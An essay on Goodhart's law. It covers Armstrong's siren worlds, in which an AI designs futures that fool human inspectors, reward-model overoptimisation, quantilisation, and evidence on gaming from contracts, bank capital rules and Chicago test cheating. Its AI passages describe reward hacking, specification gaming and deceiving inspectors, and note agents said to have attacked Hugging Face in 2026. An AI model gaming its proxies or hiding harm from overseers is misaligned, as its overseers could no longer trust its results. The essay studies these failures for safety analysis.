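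The AI would design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which seems irresistible to inspectors but hides terrible things. A whole future is far more complicated than any set of questions people could ask about it, so the AI has plenty of room to hide those things. If an automatic check came before the human inspection, the AI would simply design a world to pass both.

He then removes the AI from the story. If such worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will find them even though nobody put them there. It will also find what he calls *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but are optimised entirely to impress the inspector. People in a world that is actually good wouldn't put their effort into proving to an imaginary observer that they are happy.

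More searching makes this worse. Suppose one random option in a thousand is good and one in a million is a siren, which always scores higher on U than the good ones. The search picks the option with the highest U it finds, so once it finds a siren, it will pick that over any good option.

| Options searched | Chance of picking a good one | Chance of picking a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
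| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 37% | 63% |
| 10 million | Below 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

At first, searching more options improves the chance of finding a good one. After about 10,000, further searching does little except turn up sirens. A decision-maker who instead took the first option that passed inspection would get a siren only about 0.1% of the time, because good options are a thousand times as common as sirens.

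A commenter on Armstrong's argument objected that it needs another assumption, because if U and V are unrelated among the options that pass inspection, the one with the highest U should on average be as good as any other. The objection is correct for a search without an adversary, where whether the assumption holds depends on the options. But an adversary makes it hold by putting all its effort into U and W and none into V.

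Garrabrant's simple proxy partly addresses siren worlds, because it doesn't rely on inspectors who could be charmed, but it can't select a clean plan if nobody has submitted one. If every fast plan comes from the adversary, searching harder only finds the adversary's best plan. The decision-maker could try to remove the unnecessary steps from that plan, but would have to identify them without also removing something necessary, such as the air supply.

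### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of what happens when developers optimise a proxy increasingly hard. The proxy was a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because asking people about every answer would be too expensive.

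Asking people how good the answers really were would also have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), served as V. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each of which served as U.

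They then optimised language models against U, separately using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which has the model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest U. In both cases V first rose and then fell, even though U kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of a standard statistic (the KL divergence) for how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. The gain in V closely followed these formulas, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

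- Best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Under the first formula, V peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

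Larger reward models and more training data made V peak higher, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy was hardly better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher V and gained less from optimisation, but it did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers worked much like stopping early, and did not measurably improve the V available at a given distance from those answers.

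Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy rewards length, and optimising it produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that the formulas might break down once models became powerful enough to do so.

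More recent measurements on coding agents, such as the graphics-chip experiment by Zhao and colleagues, fit the same pattern. We can also no longer assume that agents are too weak to use adversarial means to raise their score, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 clearly could. The smooth curves from 2022 are therefore a poor basis for predicting when V will peak in systems with that ability.

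The penalty for moving away from the original answers may also fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a later proof that, when the proxy's errors have thick tails, a model can always get an arbitrarily high U with a small penalty and a low V. It only has to give, on rare occasions, an answer with an enormous error, which barely changes its average behaviour.

### Choosing from the top instead of taking the top

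Jessica Taylor's *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, is a precise way to follow Garrabrant's advice for extremal Goodhart and avoid extreme values of U. It works as follows:

1. Start from a distribution of options that the decision-maker trusts, such as the actions a person would be likely to take.
2. Rank the options by U.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction q, giving each option the same relative weight as in the original distribution.

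With q = 1, this simply imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes hard optimisation over the options in that distribution.

The method never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with. The top 1% has a total probability of 0.01, so choosing only from it multiplies the probability of everything in it by 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the rule as:

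P(option) ≤ (probability in the trusted distribution) / q

If a disastrous plan has a one-in-a-million probability among the trusted actions and q is 0.01, the quantiliser picks it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if nobody knows which plan is disastrous. Likewise, if the trusted actions do an average of $1 of damage that U doesn't measure, the quantiliser's actions do at most $100 on average. MIRI notes that no other method achieves a higher expected U under the same limit on expected harm.

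In MIRI's example, an AI system told to cure cancer could cut cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A system that maximised U might do this, but a quantiliser would be unlikely to, because people hardly ever act that way. For the same reason, a quantiliser would be unlikely to build a second AI that maximises U on its behalf, which is a standard worry about systems designed to settle for a good result.

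Making q smaller raises U by less and less. If U follows a normal distribution, the top 10% of options average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.7 and the top 0.1% average 3.4. Each step adds less than one standard deviation to U but makes the limit on harm ten times weaker.

### What if adversaries supply part of the distribution?

The limit assumes that bad options are rare to begin with. An adversary who can add options to the distribution can change that.

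| Adversary's share of the distribution | Limit with q = 0.1 | Limit with q = 0.01 | Limit with q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | None |
| 1% | 10% | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | None |

If the adversary's share is 10% and q = 0.01, the formula gives an upper bound of 10 on the probability, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The adversary can then fill the top 1% with its own options, so the quantiliser will always pick one of them. A quantiliser offers protection only if q is larger than the adversary's share.

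Repeated choices also weaken the limit. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, each with a probability of 1% in the trusted distribution, so the whole plan has a probability of one in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can make each choice up to 100 times as likely, so if it chooses one step at a time, it could take all three with certainty. If it chooses among whole plans, the probability of the harmful plan is at most 1 in 10,000. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value.

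Quantilisers also have trouble with hard tasks. If only one human-like plan in a billion would get a ship to Mars, q has to be about one in a billion to make success likely, and the limit then allows harmful plans to become a billion times as common. The LessWrong page *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Carey examined a further condition on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee is useful if U can underestimate V by only a limited amount. Without that limit, the good and bad things that U leaves out may cancel across all the trusted actions, while the top fraction contains only the bad ones.

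Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. Reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all of them:

- *Mountain car:* the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- *Hopper:* the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the robot leaned until it fell over.
- *Video pinball:* the proxy was the game's score, so the system trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

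The quantilisers learned from recordings of human play and did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But in the car and pinball tasks they did somewhat worse than a system that imitated all the recordings. They did substantially better than imitation only in the hopper task, with q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. These are small experiments with imperfect imitators, so they test the practical method more than the theorem.

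### Which method protects against what?

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* uses the example of a paperclip factory. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for the owner. Hard optimisation would choose such a factory, whereas a quantiliser drawing from a trusted distribution of ordinary factories rarely would.

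| Situation | Take the highest U | Pick from the top 1% of a trusted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage lowers U, a clean version exists, and adversaries supply 10% of options | Rejects the baggage | No protection |
| Baggage raises U but is one in a million in the trusted distribution | Selects the baggage | Selects it at most once in 10,000 tries |
| No adversary, but the errors follow the power law in the earlier example | V falls back towards 0.5 | V averages 0.99 |
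| An adversary supplies every good option | Selects the adversary's best option | No protection |

The first row supports Garrabrant's defence only if the option with the highest U is also acceptable when judged by V. That is most plausible when nothing of value depends on what U leaves out. For example, a mathematician who wants a short proof can search for the shortest one that a reliable checker accepts. Anyone can submit a proof, adding lines only makes it longer, and an extremely short proof does no harm.

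Quantilisation suits the opposite case, where extreme values of U are dangerous but the options come from a source that adversaries can barely influence, such as a record of what trusted staff have done. It works poorly for an open call for proposals, where an adversary can submit a thousand entries as easily as one and so make up as much of the distribution as it likes.

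## Do simple rules resist gaming in human institutions?

Employers, bank regulators and schools have long used both simple and complicated metrics on people with a strong motive to game them. Their experience is only indirect evidence about Garrabrant's defence. In the Mars example, a search compares finished plans and rejects those that carry baggage. But an institution usually announces a rule, and the people it judges then change what they do, what they report, or both. Nobody searches for the maximum of U, so the slack argument doesn't apply. The evidence can still show whether a simple U leaves people fewer ways to raise their scores without raising V.

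### Why a fixed share of output is hard to game

Many salespeople earn a fixed percentage of their sales, although economic models often recommend far more complicated pay. In 1987, Holmström and Milgrom suggested that such linear rules are popular because they are robust. In their model, a worker keeps adjusting effort over time, and the employer could base pay on every rise and fall in output, but the best scheme uses only the final total. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, points out that this is because the worker's attitude to risk never changes, so the best incentive is the same at every moment. Holmström and Milgrom themselves thought their model did not make the case for robustness very well.

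Carroll makes the case differently. The employer knows some of the things the worker could do, but not all of them, and judges each pay scheme by its worst possible result. Here U is output, which the employer can see, and V is what the employer keeps after paying the worker. Both sides care only about average amounts, and pay can't be negative. With a fixed share, the argument goes as follows:

1. The employer knows of at least one way to do the job, and can calculate what the worker would gain from it after subtracting the cost of effort.
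2. The worker may know other ways, but will choose one only if it gains at least as much.
3. The worker's pay is at least as large as this gain, because effort never costs less than nothing.
4. The employer's part of the output is a fixed multiple of the worker's pay, so it also has a minimum.

In Carroll's example, the worker gets a third of output and is sure of gaining at least 400. The employer keeps twice what the worker is paid, so the employer is sure of at least 800 without knowing what the worker will do.

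A bonus for reaching a threshold is easier to game than a share of output. Suppose honest work takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 100, and produces either 600 or 1,200 with equal probability. The employer could pay a third of output, or a bonus of 300 whenever output reaches 600. Honest work earns 300 on average either way. But the worker knows two tricks the employer hasn't thought of. One is to stop as soon as output reaches 600, which reduces the loss from effort to 20. The other is a gamble that takes no effort and produces 600 seven times out of ten and otherwise nothing.

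| What the worker does | Average output | Worker's gain with the bonus | Worker's gain with a third of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| Stops at 600 | 600 | 280 | 180 |
| Gambles | 420 | 210 | 140 |

With the bonus, the worker stops at 600 and the employer keeps 300 instead of 600. If the worker gets a third of output instead, honest work pays better than either trick. The worker would still be tempted by some shortcuts, such as one that produced 610 with no effort, but the employer would then keep about 407. Whatever tricks exist, the share guarantees the employer at least 400, compared with only 200 under the bonus.

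Carroll proves that no single pay scheme gives the employer a better guarantee than the best fixed share of output. The proof replaces any other scheme with one in which pay follows a straight line against output. For the bonus, the employer's worst outcomes lie on the line from no output and no pay to an output of 600 and pay of 300, so the replacement scheme gives the worker half of output. It never pays less than the bonus, so the worker's guaranteed gain cannot fall. In this example it rises to 350, and because the two sides split output equally, the employer is guaranteed 350 too. The best share is √(c/E), where c is the cost of honest work and E is its average output. With c at 100 and E at 900, the best share is a third, which gives the guarantee of 400.

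A fixed share also gives a worker the same incentive at every level of output, whereas a worker who has already earned a bonus has no reason to produce more. Carroll and Meng (2016) examine this advantage in a related model in *Robust contracting with additive noise*.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that even here an employer can improve the guarantee by choosing at random between fixed shares. Carroll had expected this, because no single set of hidden tricks is the worst case for every pay scheme.

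The result has two limits that matter for adversarial Goodhart. First, it protects against unknown actions but not against a bad measure. A university that pays a fixed sum per paper is using a linear rule, and researchers can still split one paper into three. Second, the guarantee fails if the worker can gain enough privately from bad actions, such as stealing the output. If a rival firm offered the worker in the example 1,000 to produce nothing, the worker would accept even if the employer offered the entire output, which is worth only 800 after the cost of effort. Carroll's argument therefore applies better to people who game a reward than to adversaries who already had a valuable W of their own.

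### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

Bank regulators have used a simple metric and a complicated one for the same purpose. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners rather than lenders, and it absorbs losses first. V is the bank's ability to survive losses, and banks often prefer to hold less capital than V requires. The simple metric is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets. The complicated one divides capital by risk-weighted assets, in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one.

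Suppose a bank has €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans, half with a risk weight of 20% and half with a weight of 100%. Its leverage ratio is 4%. Its risk-weighted assets are €60 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 6.7%. If the bank then uses its own model to give the riskier half a weight of 60%, its risk-weighted assets fall to €40 billion and the ratio rises to 10%. The bank has no more capital than before, and its leverage ratio is still 4%.

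International banking rules originally used a few fixed risk weights. Basel II, a reform that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates of risk. Many banks now have more than 100 risk models with thousands of adjustable numbers, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

The financial crisis soon tested both metrics. In a sample of about 100 banks worldwide, each with over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, these 37 had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

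The leverage ratio, the simpler metric, did not always predict bank failures better. Among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, 442 failed, and the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure but the leverage ratio was not. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) analysed 417 American failures and found that the leverage ratio worked better for large banks, while both ratios were important for small ones. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani) found that the leverage ratio did about as well as risk-weighted ratios over one or two years, but that risk-weighted ratios tended to do better over longer periods.

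Resistance to gaming is only one possible reason for the leverage ratio's success with large banks. Complicated models can also fail because they require estimating too many numbers from too few crises. Simulations by Aikman et al. suggest that simple methods are more likely to outperform complicated ones when data are scarce and extreme losses are relatively common, and this would be true even if every bank were honest.

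The leverage ratio may also have predicted well because many banks had no reason to game it, since no international rule set a minimum before the crisis. American banks did have to meet a minimum, and they could have done so while moving into riskier assets. That might explain why the ratio predicted failures poorly among the 8,500. But Yang found that it worked well for large American banks, which counts against this explanation.

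### One borrower, two estimates of risk

Behn and colleagues found a way to separate gaming from honest error. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models to help set their capital requirements. Regulators approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each of these banks had capital requirements that depended on its own estimates for only some of its loans.

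A firm might borrow from two of these banks, with one loan already under the new system and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the same thing, the firm's chance of defaulting within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. But for the same firm in the same year, the reported risk was 22 to 29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital the bank needed. For a firm with a typical default risk of 0.38%, that reduced the required capital by roughly 12.5 to 17.5%.

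The estimates were also lower than later default rates. If banks had used the actual rates, the capital required for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

An unexpectedly bad economy can't easily explain the gap between two estimates for the same firm in the same year. Regulators also required the banks to start with well-tested models, so they didn't start with their worst ones. The pattern also matched the banks' incentives. Banks short of capital reported lower risk, and banks understated risk most for safe-looking firms, where a small reduction in estimated risk saves the most capital.

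The banks understated risk more on loans they issued after the reform than on those they had issued shortly before it. Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of fraud, and the banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. A model that had worked reasonably well became less accurate once a bank could save money by lending where the model underestimated risk. The effect on the banking system was substantial, because banks using their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

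### Does a leverage ratio reward risk?

The usual objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires a bank to hold the same capital against a government bond as against a speculative loan. This gives the bank a reason to choose whichever pays more, usually the riskier one.

How far this goes depends on what other rules apply. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets, or €30 billion after risk weighting, and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which is €2.4 billion. A new rule then requires capital of at least 3% of all assets, which raises the requirement to €3 billion. The bank can now replace safe loans with riskier ones without needing more capital, until its risk-weighted assets reach €37.5 billion and the 8% rule also requires €3 billion. Beyond that, more risk again requires more capital.

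Kiema and Jokivuolle (2014), in *Does a leverage ratio requirement increase bank stability?*, predict this response from banks that had specialised in safe loans. They add that it would make banks more alike, so misjudging one type of loan could hurt many of them at once. Their model still supports a leverage requirement well above the one in force when they wrote.

Banks do seem to have taken slightly more risk. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk taking and bank stability*, estimate that banks constrained by the leverage ratio raised their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5% of total assets. At the top of that range, the bank in the example would have risk-weighted assets of €32.5 billion. With €3 billion of capital, its risk-weighted ratio would be 9.2%, compared with 8% before the new rule. An earlier version of the study, Grill, Lang and Smith's *The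 Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, used a large sample of EU banks and estimated that the requirement would significantly reduce the chance of failure among highly leveraged banks.

These estimates measure risk partly by the weights that banks have a reason to understate. If banks moved into loans whose official weights were too low, the true increase in risk was larger than estimated. Banks responded in the direction critics predicted, but the reported response is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra capital.

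Banks can also respond by trying to change the rule. *Relaxing bank leverage rules carries real risk, BoE warns*, an article by Global Relay, reports that lobby groups in Britain and the United States have called for looser leverage rules. Sam Woods, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that loosening them further would be very risky.

### A simple score that teachers could change

A school's test results are at least as simple as a leverage ratio. In 1996, Chicago's public schools began holding back pupils in some grades who scored too low on a standard test. They also put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils read at the national norm. V was how much children learned, and U was the test score. A low score could now hold a pupil back a year or damage a school's reputation.

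The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes where scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave identical runs of answers, as if somebody had filled them in. In 2003 they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

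Changing the answers was much cruder than teaching only what the test covers, which takes effort. Carroll's fixed share would not have prevented it either, because a teacher who can change answers can raise U as easily under a linear rule as under a threshold.

### Fewer inputs, independent measurement or lower stakes?

The German reform came in two versions, which allow a rough test of whether fewer adjustable inputs reduce gaming. In the basic version, a bank estimated only the chance of default, and the regulator fixed the other main numbers. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose after a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point. Behn and colleagues found that capital requirements matched actual losses less closely in the advanced version. Banks chose which version to use, so differences between the banks may explain part of this result.

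The German data also show that a complicated metric can be accurate when gaming it brings no reward. The same banks' estimates lacked this downward bias for loans still awaiting approval under the new system, where low estimates saved no capital and a bank had to show its regulator that its models worked. The banks charged higher interest rates on loans already under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. But a regulator can't get this accuracy just by lowering the stakes, because a capital requirement has to affect how much capital a bank needs.

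Chicago provides the clearest evidence for independent measurement. In 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes where Jacob and Levitt's method had found that cheating was likely. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept their gains. The retest was no simpler than the original test, but teachers could no longer alter the results. American bank regulators took a similar precaution in the nineteenth century by asking for reports on surprise dates, so that banks couldn't make their accounts look better in advance.

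Independent measurement therefore has the strongest support of the three. Simplicity helped with banks mainly because a leverage ratio doesn't depend on their own estimates of risk. In Chicago, a single number was still easy to game as long as the people judged by it could change it.
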